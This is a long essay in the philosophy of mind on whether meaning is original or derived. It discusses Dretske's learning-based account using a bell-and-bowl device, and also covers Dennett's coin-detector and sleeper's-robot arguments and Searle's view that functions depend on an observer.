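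The thermostat is meant to show, by contrast, what is special about the rat. The metal strip in an ordinary thermostat bends with the temperature, and somebody wired it to the furnace for that reason, so it has the function of indicating temperature. So far the two cases match. But what the strip indicates affected the wiring only because an engineer knew about it, and Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, accordingly describes the designer as determining the strip's function. The strip's meaning is therefore derived. In the rat, C's correlation with the light affected the wiring through conditioning, and the wiring would have come out the same if nobody had ever thought about what C indicates. An experimenter did build the box, and whether a builder's role makes a learned function derived after all is a separate dispute. In the wild, a bird that eats a foul-tasting butterfly learns to leave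 the next one alone without any experimenter.

### A bell, a bowl and a weight

The following device is an illustration and not one of Dretske's examples. It has a detector that switches on whenever a bell rings, and a motor that drives it to a food bowl. A connection of strength *w* runs from the detector to the motor. When *w* is 0.5 or more, the bell makes the device drive to the bowl on its own. At the start *w* is 0, so a trainer pushes the device to the bowl at each ring. If there is food in the bowl, *w* goes up by 0.1, and if there is none, *w* goes down by 0.1. After *n* rings, *k* of them with food, the weight is therefore

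*w* = 0.1 × *k* − 0.1 × (*n* − *k*).

With food at nine of ten rings, *w* ends at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the device now goes to the bowl whenever it detects the bell. With food at five of ten, the increases and decreases cancel and *w* ends at 0. The detector worked equally well in both cases, the bell rang the same number of times, and the trainer pushed just as often. Only the frequency of food with the ring differed. Any explanation of why only the first device moves at the bell therefore has to mention the correlation between bell and food.

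Suppose a programmer takes an untrained device and types in 0.8, a number she drew from a hat. Her device behaves like the trained one, and inspecting their present circuits would not tell them apart. But the correlation between bell and food explains the wiring only in the trained device. On Dretske's account, the trained device's detector has acquired the function of indicating food, while the programmed device's detector merely happens to drive a motor. If she had chosen 0.8 because she knew that the bell usually went with food, the correlation would help explain the wiring, but only through her knowledge, as with the thermostat.

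The line between these cases isn't sharp. If the learning rule keeps running in the programmed device and food accompanies nine of the next ten rings, *w* will be 1.6, half of it due to the hat and half to the correlation. Dretske wrote that C gets its meaning "at the very moment" when what it indicates becomes relevant to explaining what it does. That moment is hard to find here, because the weight first changes at the first ring, but the device doesn't drive off by itself until several rings later. This is probably not a serious problem, since species don't acquire wings at a particular moment either.

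### The owner who rings for rain

In Beckermann's objection, Hasso is a dog that runs to the kitchen when he hears a bell. One day his owner decides to ring the bell if and only if it is raining. From then on the ring objectively means rain, but Hasso still runs to the kitchen and is perhaps surprised to find nothing to eat.

The argument is that if Hasso runs *because* the ring means that there is food, he would not have run if it had meant something else. But the ring now does mean something else, and he has still run. Beckermann thinks the same reasoning applies to people. If the meaning "fire" alone could make someone shout, that person would have to shout at every sign with that meaning, including sentences in languages he had never learned. Beckermann concludes that dogs and people respond to whatever meaning they have come to associate with a sign.

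Beckermann was criticising the 1985 address, in which Dretske had talked as if meaning could produce a movement immediately. The objection succeeds against that address, but Dretske can answer it by distinguishing triggering causes from structuring causes. Beckermann changes the bell's meaning on the day of the run and leaves Hasso's past as it was, which tests for a triggering cause. To test for a structuring cause, one has to change the past. If the bell had always gone with rain, Hasso would never have started running to the kitchen when he heard it.

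A new correlation has to change the device's weight before it can change what the device does. Suppose that training has left *w* at 0.8 when the owner begins to ring for rain, and that over the next ten rings the bowl has food in it only at the last. The device still drives to the bowl at the first four rings, as *w* falls from 0.8 to 0.5. By the fifth ring *w* is down to 0.4 and the bell no longer moves the device. If the trainer goes back to pushing it, *w* falls to −0.1 after nine rings and the single meal raises it to 0.

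Dretske can even use the case to support his view. During those four wasted trips the detector still has the function of indicating food, and there is no food, so the device is in error. If a state meant whatever it currently correlated with, the detector would have switched to meaning rain and would not have been in error, but Hasso's astonishment suggests that it was.

On this account, what the bell indicates today makes no difference to what the device does today. Nine earlier meals changed *w*, and *w* now determines how the device responds. *Explaining Behavior* accepts this, but some readers think it gives content too small a causal role. *Mental Contents in a World of Causes* argues that contents can also be triggering causes. Ludwig objects that when we ask why someone opened a window, we aren't asking about that person's distant past. He imagines that you are convinced that somebody,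 perhaps you yourself, has existed for exactly five minutes. He thinks you would still comfortably explain what this person does by citing reasons, although there has been no time for any learning.

Dretske has to hold that such a person has no beliefs yet, and that explanations that cite such beliefs are false, however natural they feel. This is harder to accept about a person than about the programmed device, which is in the same position, so our reaction to Ludwig's case may depend on something other than learning, such as the person's being conscious.

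### Sea slugs and butterflies

Dretske described learning with little neurobiology, so Lockery and Stich checked his account against what was known. Physiologists had long since found internal indicators, cells that respond to particular touches and sights. They had also found regions of the brain and spinal cord that produce blinks and twitches when stimulated. Lockery and Stich still needed to check the link between the indicators and these regions.

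In 1989 little was known about how that link forms in operant conditioning, the rat's kind of learning, so Lockery and Stich turned to classical conditioning, which physiologists understood better. They argued that the difference doesn't matter for Dretske's purposes, because in both kinds of learning many indicators could have gained control of the movement, and the one that did was the one that indicated the relevant event.

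The best-understood case was the marine mollusc *Aplysia*, which draws in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. A shock to the tail produces a much stronger withdrawal. Experimenters paired tail shocks with activity in one of the siphon's sensory neurons but not another. Afterwards the gill responded more strongly to the paired neuron but not to the other. Researchers later traced the change to the synapse between the sensory neuron and the motor neuron.

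This is nearly a biological version of *w*, except that the connection exists before training and learning only strengthens it. Comparing learning to wiring up a thermostat suggests that it creates a new connection, but Lockery and Stich rightly thought that this difference didn't matter. The theory requires what C indicates to explain why this neuron, rather than its neighbour, gained control, and it can do so whether learning strengthens a synapse or creates one.

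They were much less impressed with the theory as an account of human thought. Human beliefs can be very specific. Oedipus believed that it would be good to marry Jocasta but did not believe that it would be good to marry his mother. Fred can believe that the stone in his wife's ring is a diamond even though he can't tell a diamond from a fake. But a state that indicates one thing usually indicates many others, and the theory has to use the state's function to pick out which of them it represents.

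They tried this on one of Dretske's own examples. Monarch butterflies store a noxious substance from the milkweed they feed on, and a bird that eats one soon learns to avoid them. Viceroy butterflies look like monarchs but are harmless, and the bird avoids them too. A few monarchs are also harmless. The state that makes the bird turn away might therefore represent noxious monarchs, monarchs in general, or monarchs and viceroys together.

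Dretske's rule is that a state represents the condition whose indication explains the state's wiring. Only noxious monarchs ever punished the bird, so its state should represent noxious monarchs. Lockery and Stich object that the rule gives the wrong result for a rat that gets food at only some flashes of a light. The rat's state would represent only the flashes that came with food, when surely the rat has learned about the light. Otherwise, they think, nothing explains why it presses at the other flashes. One could reply that the rat can't tell one flash from another, but the bird can't tell a monarch from a viceroy either. If a state represents whatever the animal can't tell apart, each state represents everything that sets it off, and no animal is ever mistaken.

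The argument about the rat is weaker than it looks. Dretske can explain why the rat presses the lever after an unrewarded flash. The flash produces C, and C causes the pressing. Whether C is then true or false is a separate question, and it doesn't seem absurd to say that a rat has got something wrong when it presses a lever that brings no reward.

Stich's case of the following year is harder to answer. In his apparatus, the experimenter closes switch A, which turns on the light and also closes switch B, which connects the lever to the dispenser. The rat's state now indicates that the light is on, that A is closed, that B is closed, that pressing the lever will produce a pellet of Rat Chow, that pressing it will produce food, and that the city has electricity. Stich is willing to dismiss the last of these, but he sees no way to choose among several of the others. They held on exactly the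 same occasions, so the rat's training doesn't distinguish them.

He added that his point does not depend on the artificial box. In his example, a dog named Fido hides in the basement when he hears his master fumbling with the door lock, because the master both fumbles and beats him when drunk. Fido's state might be about a noise, a drunk man or a coming beating.

Dretske gave a partial reply in his article "Misrepresentation", as Richardson reports. Some animals can detect the same thing in several ways and can learn new ones. No single stimulus is then necessary, and the list of stimuli that set off the state keeps changing, but we expect the state's content to stay the same. So the content should be the thing that all these stimuli go with. If the device with the bowl also had a nose, and learned to drive off at certain smells as well as at the bell, it would be more natural to say that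 the shared state is about food than about the bell or a smell.

That answers one of Stich's questions, whether a state is about the signal or the thing signalled. It doesn't settle whether the state is about food or Rat Chow, or about a drunk Clyde or a nasty one, since all the routes may lead to both. Richardson judged Dretske's direct reply to Stich inadequate. He thought the puzzle could be solved, but only with a proper analysis of functions, which Dretske had never supplied.

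A belief, unlike a recruited state, can also lead to many different actions. Ludwig observes that if I believe you have insulted me, I may return the insult, hit you, plot your downfall or do nothing, depending on what else I believe and want. Recruitment ties a state to one movement, so it explains at most that movement. Beckermann had noticed the same flexibility in his dog, Hasso. If Hasso is already in the kitchen when the bell rings, he turns round. If the door is shut, he may jump out of a window and come back in through the garden. If he isn't hungry, he goes on dozing. Beckermann inferred that Hasso had linked the bell to a fact about the kitchen rather than to a movement, and he saw no reason in principle why a machine with senses could not learn to do the same.

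Dretske could say that learning recruits a state for a role that depends on the creature's other states. Ludwig thought it unclear whether that was coherent, because reinforcement acts on what reaches the animal's own nerves, and a role suited to a distant fact would have to be sensitive to that fact. Ludwig was right to ask for an explanation, but he did not show that none is possible. In the simple device, only what happens at the bowl changes *w* directly, yet *w* ends up depending on the owner's habits with the bell.

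Lockery and Stich didn't want to abandon the theory. A complete account of a bird's circuits would not explain why it avoids viceroys when another bird of its species eats them. To explain that, we need to know what the bird has eaten and what its internal state correlates with in its habitat. They thought this kind of explanation was worth having for animals, whether or not it helps with the case of Oedipus.

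### Reliable signs and useful ones

In 1992 the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued that Dretske's attempt to explain representation by combining correlation with function had failed, although he thought the way it failed pointed towards a better theory. The device shows one way in which correlation or function can be present without the other.

Dretske's strict definition of indication allows no exceptions, and according to Ludwig, Dretske confirmed this in 1990 in reply to critics. Food was in the bowl at only nine of the ten rings, so by that definition the detector never indicated food. It reliably indicated only the bell, yet the weight still rose to 0.8.

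Learning strengthens a response that brings enough benefit, and a signal's reliability matters only insofar as it affects that benefit. Suppose the meals are rich and the trips take little effort, so that finding food raises *w* by 0.4 while an empty bowl still lowers it by 0.1. With food at just three of ten rings, *w* ends at 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5, and the device sets off by itself at every ring, although most rings lead to an empty bowl. Animals are often in this position. A rabbit does well to bolt at every rustle, even though most rustles are only the wind.

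Dretske could relax the definition and count C as a sign of F if it makes F more likely. Three in ten is a good sign if the bowl is almost always empty at other times. But then it is less obvious that a wasted trip is an error, because the device was trained to take a chance on every ring and is doing so. One can still say that the detector is for finding food and fails seven times in ten, much as an acorn is for growing into an oak and nearly always fails. On that view, though, what the state is about depends mostly on the function and very little on indication, which was supposed to be the raw material of meaning.

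### What actually did the wiring

Dretske had promised that a state's meaning would help to explain behaviour. But by his own definition, C has the function of indicating food only once learning has recruited it, so the function comes too late to explain the recruitment. This was Ludwig's main objection. He argued that C's past indication of F explains the wiring, and that C now represents F as a result of the same history. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker had charged the theory with circularity. Richardson agreed that the theory as it stood was circular, but thought that a notion he called a "standby function" would repair it.

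At a meeting in 1991, Dretske replied to Ludwig that a state's content serves as a pointer to the past facts that were the actual causes. We do explain things this way. A doctor who attributes peeling skin to sunburn is telling the patient that the sun caused it, although the peeling comes from damaged cells and would be the same if a lamp had damaged them. Ludwig found the reply implausible and asked why, in that case, we don't simply mention the past facts. The obvious answer is that we seldom know them in detail. The more serious problem is that Dretske had set out to show that meaning itself has a causal role, which a pointer to past causes lacks.

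Hofmann and Schulte (2014) took the argument further in *The structuring causes of behavior*. They argue that facts about meaning can be structuring causes only if we distinguish meanings so finely that the result is deeply counterintuitive. Even then, they argue, facts about what a state indicated are better candidates, and facts of co-instantiation (that C and F were present together on certain occasions) are better still.

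We can check this last step with the bell. Suppose someone tosses a coin before each ring to decide whether to fill the bowl, so that food does not depend on the bell. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses, ten have exactly nine heads. About one device in a hundred will therefore find food at nine rings out of ten by luck, and its weight will end at 0.8 like that of any other trained device. Its detector never indicated food, even on a relaxed definition. The individual occasions when food accompanied a ring raised *w*. The same presumably goes for the sea slug. Its synapse grows stronger when activity in the neuron coincides with a shock, and an electrode could supply that activity without anything touching the siphon.

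A defender of Dretske can answer that bell and food do not usually coincide by luck. Normally, food was there at nine rings because the owner rang after filling the bowl. That dependence explains why bell and food kept occurring together, and so indirectly explains the weight. This seems right, and it restores indication to the explanation. But it gives meaning no role there, because on Dretske's definition a state acquires meaning only after the wiring is done.

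That is a bigger problem for his account of how reasons move us to act than for his answer to Searle's charge of borrowed meaning. The causes of the trained device's 0.8 include a bell, some meals and an owner who filled the bowl before ringing, but they don't include anyone's opinion about what the detector stands for.

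## 1987–2006: does having a maker make a meaning borrowed?

Learning, rather than anyone's opinion about the detector, set its weight *w*. But the device's makers chose the learning rule, decided that food in the bowl would raise *w*, and gave the device a way to detect bells. A critic can accept everything Dretske wrote about recruitment and still object that the machine's meanings are borrowed from the people who designed it to learn.

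Dretske thought that something with a maker could still have original intentionality. According to Dennett's *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), he thought people could in principle create an artefact that "acquired original intentionality", but not one that had it at the moment of creation. Dennett reports this position without giving an argument for it. His own answer to the critic was more radical. He argued that people have a maker too, natural selection. He first said this in a chapter of *The Intentional Stance* (1987), and returned to it in a 1990 essay, "The Myth of Original Intentionality". The 1987 chapter also appeared in a sourcebook on artificial intelligence as *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988).

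### The coin detector in Panama

Dennett began with a case he expected his opponents to accept. He called the device that accepts quarters in an American soft-drink machine a "two-bitser". When someone inserts a quarter, the device goes into a state, Q, that we might describe as meaning "quarter here now". Certain metal slugs also put it into Q. Nothing inside the device makes Q mean "quarter" rather than "quarter or slug", and accepting a slug counts as an error only because the machine's owners want quarters.

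Now someone ships the device to Panama. Standard vending machines cannot distinguish American quarters from the quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984, because American mints struck both from the same stock. The device works as before, but its new owners want quarter-balboas, so an American quarter now counts as a slug.

Dennett and Haugeland, following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, say that why the device is there determines whether its first acceptance of a balboa is a correct detection or a mistake left over from ten years of detecting quarters. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it for its ability to detect balboas, the first acceptance is correct. If it arrived by mistake, the first acceptance means nothing, though later ones will mean something once people notice that the device is useful. Dennett also imagined giving the device a counter, which reads 1,435,792 when it leaves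 the United States and 1,435,793 after the first balboa, but this primitive memory doesn't settle whether that detection was correct.

The new owners need not intend anything in particular. Dennett pointed out that they might just fall into the habit of relying on the device, much as Darwin thought people had changed their domestic animals by unconscious selection.

He then applied the same reasoning to frogs. A frog's eye responds to small dark moving spots, which in the wild are nearly always flies, and the response triggers its tongue. Suppose scientists rescue a dying species by moving it to a zoo with no flies, where keepers launch food pellets past the frogs. Frogs that detect pellets better eat more and leave more offspring. After enough generations it would be stubborn to insist that the state in the frog's eye still means "fly", but its meaning did not change at any particular moment.

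Dennett meant to extend the argument to people next. He repeated a story, which he did not vouch for, that the Siamese once had a word for cats but had seen only Siamese cats. He thought there might be no fact about whether the word already applied to other kinds when they first met them, because the question had never come up.

He may well be right about the cats, but the example doesn't show that anyone's meaning is borrowed, since an unborrowed meaning could be vague and a borrowed one can be precise, like an airport code's. The examples do support the claim that a state's meaning depends on its history and function. Dretske already believed that about the rat, so he could accept much of what Dennett said about the frogs without conceding that rats are like vending machines.

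### Two black boxes

Dennett understood Dretske to be objecting that artefacts' meanings never play a causal role in what they do. He replied with a fable about two boxes joined by a wire. Pressing one button on box A makes a red light flash on box B, and pressing the other makes a green light flash. Each press sends a different string of ten thousand bits down the wire. If scientists alter a string on its way, box B almost always flashes an amber light instead. They can trace any string that turns on the red light through the computer in box B, step by step, and see why it does so, but they cannot find anything that these strings have in common.

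The builders then explain that each box contains a large database of facts about the world, which they compiled separately and in different computer languages. The first button makes box A send an English sentence that is true according to its database, and the second makes it send one that is false. Box B translates the sentence and checks it against its own database. Anyone can now produce a red string by writing a short true sentence, such as "Houses are bigger than peanuts." Dennett concluded that nobody could explain the regularity without using some notion of meaning or truth.

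The example of the boxes is a good answer to anyone who thinks that meaning plays no role in any artefact. But it doesn't show that the meaning belongs to the boxes, since their builders had filled the databases with their own beliefs. Dretske could say of the boxes, as he did of the thermostat, that the facts affected the wiring only through somebody's knowledge of them. Dennett anticipated this reply, and his next example was a machine that has to find things out for itself.

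### The sleeper's robot

Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to be frozen until 2401. Your capsule will need energy and protection for more than four hundred years, and you can't rely on your descendants to look after it. A fixed installation couldn't move if somebody decided to build a motorway there, so you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can move away from danger and look for energy.

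You will be unconscious, so the robot must make its own plans. It needs sensors, a way to recognise energy sources, and the ability to form new goals as circumstances change. Other people have had the same idea, so it will have to compete and cooperate with their robots, some of which may be parasites. After a century or two it may be pursuing projects that have little to do with you. Another robot might persuade it to give up its mission.

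Dennett imagined a robot built to preserve a sleeping person. Anyone who thinks that artefacts have only derived intentionality has to say that the sleeper is the source of whatever the robot's states mean, however far its projects drift from the sleeper's interests. Dennett called this "client centrism". He argued that it has the awkward consequence that our own intentionality is derived too, because on the biologist Richard Dawkins's picture of evolution, our bodies are survival machines that natural selection built to preserve our genes. If our intentionality is original, the robot's could be too.

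The sleeper has thoughts and genes do not, so a critic can consistently hold that the robot's intentionality is derived and ours is not. But the critic must then accept the odd consequence that a designer, by understanding what the robot's sensors were for, deprived the robot of a meaning it could have had if a mindless process had produced the same sensors. The fact that nobody planned my kidneys doesn't make them any more mine, and it is hard to see why thoughts should be different.

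Dretske's position avoids this oddity in part, since he allowed that the robot could come to mean things through its own experience, but he denied that it meant anything when it was first built. Dennett thought this put too much weight on the past. If good engineering and long experience can each produce the same working structure, he saw no reason to count only the experience. He cared more about whether a machine could respond flexibly to whatever came next, and he treated a record of learning as an important symptom of that ability.

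### Is our intentionality derived too?

Dennett, as quoted in *natural teleology and logic*, describes his opponents as believing that some artefacts may have intentionality derived from us, while ours is "utterly underived". One could reject this view by saying either that ours is derived too or that the distinction between original and derived intentionality makes no sense.

Dennett mostly argued that human intentionality is derived too. In a 1987 passage quoted in Nanay's *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines* (2006), he wrote that our intentionality is real but "highly derived, and in just the same way" as that of robots, maps and books. In 1990 he wrote that our genes, not we, are the "Unmeant Meaners", and that there is no room for any more absolute kind of intentionality than this. By 1995 he was putting more weight on what a survival machine can become, and he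 concluded that the sleeper's robot could be "an autonomous creator of meanings, in the fullest sense". He therefore kept the word "derived" and applied it to everyone, but gave up the idea that derived meaning is lesser.

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied in 2005 that "The Myth of Original Intentionality" seems to argue for four different claims:

1. People have no original intentionality.
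2. All the intentionality that people do have is derived.
3. "Original" and "derived" do not mark a real difference.
4. Nothing whatever has original intentionality.

They held that Dennett had not established any of these claims for the contents of thoughts. The claims are only loosely connected. The fourth implies the first, but the first could be true and the fourth false if, say, natural selection had original intentionality and we got ours from it. The second is hard to combine with the third, since there is little point in saying that all our intentionality is derived if "derived" doesn't contrast with anything.

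The restriction to thoughts matters because of Dennett's favourite comparison, between a shopping list on paper and one in the head. He thought the two had exactly the same status. The word "eggs" on the paper means eggs because shoppers read it that way. If the remembered item also needed a reader, the reader's own thoughts would need another, and so on without end. Dennett did not believe in such a reader, and wrote that the items' meaning depends on their role in a larger scheme of purposes. But then the remembered item, unlike the written word, gets its meaning without anybody interpreting it.

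Adams and Aizawa also objected that Dennett never properly dealt with the problem of a "lone thinker". A creature that had always been alone could presumably still think about the rock in front of it, with nobody to borrow the meaning from. Dennett could answer that it borrows the meaning from the process that shaped it, but that answer depends on how well evolution compares to a designer.

### Can evolution play the designer's part?

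Nanay examined the comparison as a question in the philosophy of biology. He granted Dennett that evolution's lack of plans might not matter, as long as natural selection explains our intentionality the way a programmer's design explains a computer's, but he doubted that it does.

Nanay's first doubt comes from a dispute over what selection can explain. Suppose an animal has two offspring, and a mutation gives one of them a useful trait. The other dies young. The survivor has a daughter, who inherits the trait. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that mutation and inheritance explain why the daughter has it, and that her uncle's death does not. In his view, selection removes animals without the trait but does not give it to any animal. Karen Neander replied that selection does help to explain such traits when its effects accumulate over generations. Nanay also criticized Sober, but he pointed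 out that Dennett's argument depends on Neander being right.

A theory based on learning does not depend on which side is right. Selection works on a population by removing some of its members, whereas the meals at the bowl changed the weight in a single device, which then behaved differently. Nanay lists Dretske among those who shared Sober's doubts, which may explain why Dretske relied so heavily on learning.

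Nanay also doubted that something counts as derived whenever something else partly explains it. His shirt was white partly because he had not spilled coffee on it that morning, but nobody would call its colour derived. He proposed that a computer's intentionality is derived because the programmer's work is enough to explain what the computer is supposed to do. In the same way, the fact that somebody designed a corkscrew to open bottles is enough to explain why that is its function.

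Evolution selected my ancestors' hearts, however, and not mine. To get from their hearts to the function of a heart beating today, Dennett has to say that they are things of the same type, and Nanay argued that he cannot say what makes them so:

- If hearts are whatever has the function of pumping blood, the explanation is circular, because function was the thing to be explained.
- If hearts are things with a certain shape, the account leaves out malformed hearts, and a fish's heart, with its single auricle, looks quite unlike a crocodile's.
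- If hearts are organs that come from copies of the same genes, then an eagle's wing should be the same type of thing as the foreleg of some ancient amphibian, which it isn't.

An eagle's eye does seem to be the same type of thing as that amphibian's eye, which is a problem for counting only recent copies in the last case. The only difference Nanay could find is that eyes kept their function and forelimbs did not, which brings back the circularity. He concluded that a computer's intentionality is derived in a sense in which ours is not, but added that this does not show that computers cannot think.

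The second argument probably proves too much. If it works, natural selection cannot explain why hearts are for pumping blood, and every theory that bases meaning on evolved functions fails along with Dennett's. But Nanay's standard for "derived" is useful, and it has a surprising implication for machines that learn, which is that the builder's design is not enough to explain the function. Of two bell-and-bowl devices with the same design, only the one that usually found food when the bell rang acquired a detector for food. A critic could add the work of the trainer, who rang the bell and filled the bowl. The builder's and trainer's work together may well be enough to explain the function, but a very thorough schoolteacher's work might also be enough to explain what a pupil learns.

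### Two senses of "derived"

In *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality* (1996), Steven Horst thought that "derived intentionality" was ambiguous, so that the two sides of the controversy could mean different things by it. A state's meaning may be causally derived, in that somebody's thoughts helped bring it about. Or it may be conceptually dependent, in that calling the state meaningful already refers to what somebody thinks, intends or would understand by it. A printed word's meaning is derived in both senses, since somebody's thoughts caused the ink to be there, and the word's having that meaning consists in people using it that way.

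A child who learns from a teacher that Napoleon went to Elba has a causally derived belief, since it would not exist without the teacher's thoughts. But what the belief is about does not depend on its usefulness to the teacher or on how the teacher might interpret it, and it will still be about Napoleon after the teacher dies. However, a child may use the name "Napoleon" with no idea who he was except the man the teacher was talking about. If that makes the content of the child's belief depend on the teacher, plenty of adult thoughts depend on other people in the same way, and this dependence has nothing to do with who made the thinker.

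Breeders' wishes help to explain why a sheepdog's brain responds as it does to a straying sheep, but an account of what that response is about need not mention them. Shepherds who never planned anything, but fed the dogs whose flocks stayed together and neglected the rest, could have produced the same dog. Darwin called this unconscious selection, and it does not require anyone to think about what any state in the dog's brain is for.

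A programmed thermostat clearly shows the second kind of dependence. Suppose one of its registers holds "20". That pattern stands for degrees Celsius because the programmer meant it to, and it would have stood for something else if she had meant something else by it. If everyone forgot about the thermostat, its sensor would still respond to temperature, but nothing would make one reading right and another wrong, just as nothing in the coin detector makes accepting a slug a mistake.

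The trained network is the disputed case. Suppose engineers train one to recognise quarters in photographs, and by accident every quarter in the training set lies on blue felt and every slug on grey. Training strengthens the influence of an internal state that indicates blue. If the network later accepts a slug on blue felt, it has made a mistake by the engineers' standard, but by Dretske's the state has performed its function of indicating blue. The state would misrepresent only if something produced it when no blue was present.

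The engineers' thoughts helped cause this state, since the engineers chose the network and the learning rule and labelled the pictures. But they had quarters in mind, and on Dretske's account the state isn't about quarters. An explanation of what it is about has to mention the felt, the labels and the changes in the weights. The engineers' opinions are relevant only to how the pictures got their labels. A machine that weighed the coins could have attached the same labels, and training would have gone the same way.

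The network's having makers shows that its meanings are causally derived, as the child's are. To show that they are borrowed, as a printed word's meaning is, a critic has to show that the engineers' standard is the only one, and that training produced a set of weights but not, by itself, a function. The critic might object that the rat needs food while the network needs nothing. That difference could matter, but the objection doesn't depend on the network having makers, since it would apply equally to a network that had come together by chance.

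A subtler argument starts from the learning rule. The rat's ability to learn is a product of natural selection, whereas the network's learning rule exists because engineers wanted what it would produce. If a learned state inherits its function from the process that formed it, the function of the network's state still depends indirectly on the engineers' purposes, even when the state is about blue felt. But suppose a couple paid a clinic to alter an embryo's genes so that their child would learn faster. The child's way of learning would exist because other people wanted its results. It would be very strange to conclude that the meaning of the child's later thoughts about Napoleon was only borrowed from the clinic.

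## 1990–2002: Searle and Haugeland on why a function may fall short of a meaning

The network that responds to blue felt has a meaning of its own only if training can give its states a function and having a function can make a state right or wrong about something. During the 1990s Searle argued that nothing has a function unless a conscious observer values what it does. Haugeland accepted that living things have functions of their own, but he thought that performing a function properly was different from being right about something. Both objections apply even if a machine can learn, and neither depends on who built it.

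### Symbols in a wall

Searle's objection to functions grew out of an argument about computers. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, an address to the American Philosophical Association, Searle (1990) asked what fact about a brain could make it a computer. On the standard definition, which goes back to Alan Turing, a computer manipulates symbols such as 0s and 1s by rules. But the hardware contains no actual 0s or 1s. Engineers decide to treat one voltage as a 0 and another as a 1, and they could use water pipes instead. The philosopher Ned Block had even described logic gates that use cats, mice and cheese.

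In 1980 Searle had argued that rules for handling symbols do not produce meaning. He now went further and argued that being a symbol, unlike having a certain mass, is not a physical property, because something is a symbol only relative to someone who treats it as one. He said the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the program's structure. He accepted that a stricter definition of computation, which required the right causal relations among a machine's states, would probably exclude the wall. But he thought somebody would still have to assign a computational role to the states that met it.

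Dretske could accept all of this. Suppose the connection in the bell-and-bowl device is a spring rather than a stored number. Each meal tightens the spring, each empty bowl loosens it, and when it is tight enough the bell sets off the motor. An engineer might describe the spring as storing the number 0.8, but the device would drive to the bowl whether or not anyone described it that way. Dretske's account refers to the bell, the meals and the changing tension, none of which depends on anyone treating anything as a symbol.

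Haugeland also agreed with Searle that original meaning cannot come from an observer. He compares explaining thought by anyone's interpretive attitudes to making candy out of candy, in a passage that Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality III* quotes.

But Searle's reason for thinking that symbols need an observer also applies to functions. He accepted that scientists might find a pattern of events in a brain that matched the steps of a program, but denied that this would show the brain was *functioning* as a computer. Similarly, explorers might find rocks shaped like chairs, but the rocks would function as chairs only if somebody used or regarded them as chairs. If every function depends on an observer in this way, so does the function that Dretske thought learning gives to a detector.

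### Hearts that thump

Searle made the general claim in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) and developed it in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). A screwdriver would have the same mass if there were no people, so its mass is an intrinsic feature. Its being a screwdriver is observer-relative, because it depends on people who make it, use it or regard it as one. Searle thought a heart's function was observer-relative too, though many biologists would say it is as intrinsic as the heart's mass.

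Searle accepted that hearts pump blood and that animals die when their hearts stop, whatever anyone thinks about it. But calling pumping the heart's *function* adds that a heart is supposed to pump and that one that doesn't is defective. Searle thought this addition came from the value we place on survival. If we thought the most important thing in the world was to glorify God by making thumping noises, he wrote, the noisier heart would be the better heart.

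He did not mean that functions are a matter of opinion. Given that biologists value survival, they can discover what an organ is for, and they can get it wrong. His claim was that the discovery involves no facts about the organ beyond causal ones. Combined with Dretske's account of error, it leads to the following argument:

1. A learned state can misrepresent something only if it has a function that it can fail to perform.
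2. To have a function is to be supposed to do something.
3. Causes, including everything that happened during learning, determine what a thing does but not what it is supposed to do.
4. So a learned state has a function, and can misrepresent something, only relative to an observer who values what it does.

If this is right, the meaning of such a state is derived, even if nobody designed the state or has ever read it.

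Searle had considered a reflex that learns. When someone drives along a bumpy road, their eyes turn to cancel the movements of their head. Fluid moving in the inner ear sets off signals that reach the eye muscles along two pathways, and Searle says that one of them "can 'learn'". If the driver puts on magnifying spectacles, the same head movement comes to produce a different eye movement, and feedback mechanisms correct the system's errors. Searle thought this reflex had no more intentionality than a plant that turns its leaves towards the sun. The reflex keeps the image on the retina steady, and we call this its function because we want to see well.

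If someone spins in an office chair for a while and stops suddenly, the fluid in the inner ear keeps moving, and the eyes move as if the head had begun to turn the other way. We would naturally say that the inner ear is sending a false signal. Dretske could take this literally, since such signals now control the eyes partly because earlier ones accompanied real head movements. On Searle's view, all that happened is that the fluid moved, the eyes moved and the image blurred, and calling the signal false expresses the speaker's interest in clear images.

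### A history that nobody has to value

Defenders of etiological functions reply that a thing's history does not depend on what anyone values. The philosopher Larry Wright had proposed that Z is the function of X if X is there because it does Z and Z results from X's being there. Hearts are there because earlier hearts pumped blood, and this would still be true if everyone came to value thumping. Likewise, the device's spring is tight because trips to the bowl ended in food, even if someone enjoys the hum of the motor.

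This is a good answer to the example of the thumping heart, and Searle's own account has trouble with a similar case. A doctor who hears something odd in a patient's heartbeat may save the patient's life, so the noise helps people survive, yet we don't think hearts are for making noise. The etiological account can explain why, because natural selection did not preserve hearts for being audible to doctors. Kroes (2003), in *Screwdriver Philosophy; Searle's analysis of technical functions*, found a related gap in Searle's account of tools. People can turn a screw with a coin, but a coin is not a screwdriver, and Searle does not explain the difference between what a thing is for and what it happens to be useful for.

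Searle had several objections to the etiological definition. He said that his heart would still have the function of pumping blood if Darwin's theory turned out to be false. He also said that, under the definition, colds would have the function of spreading germs, since colds would not exist if they didn't spread them. These objections show at most that the definition departs from the ordinary meaning of "function". Millikan had said that she was introducing a technical term, and Searle granted that nobody could object to that.

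His more serious objection is that the definition leaves out the norm. Rain can cut a channel into a hillside. The channel carries water, which deepens it, so the channel is there partly because it carries water. By Wright's definition, that is its function. But if a storm sends water over the sides, nothing has gone wrong with the hill. Searle could likewise say that the device's history explains why its spring is tight but doesn't make a trip to an empty bowl a mistake.

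A defender of Dretske can reply that truth and falsity may not require a norm of this kind. Someone's guess about how many hairs Napoleon had is true or false even if nobody cares which. The theory needs the device's history to divide the occasions when the detector is on into correct and incorrect ones. The history does divide them, because food helped to tighten the spring and is either in the bowl or not. The defender then has to show that this division is between truth and falsity, and not just between two kinds of occasion.

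Searle has to show that a standard exists only where a conscious being holds it. He can't just say that blind physical causes never produce norms, because he thinks physical brain processes cause beliefs, and he says that standards of truth and consistency are part of what beliefs are. His case therefore depends on what consciousness adds.

### Wanting water but not H₂O

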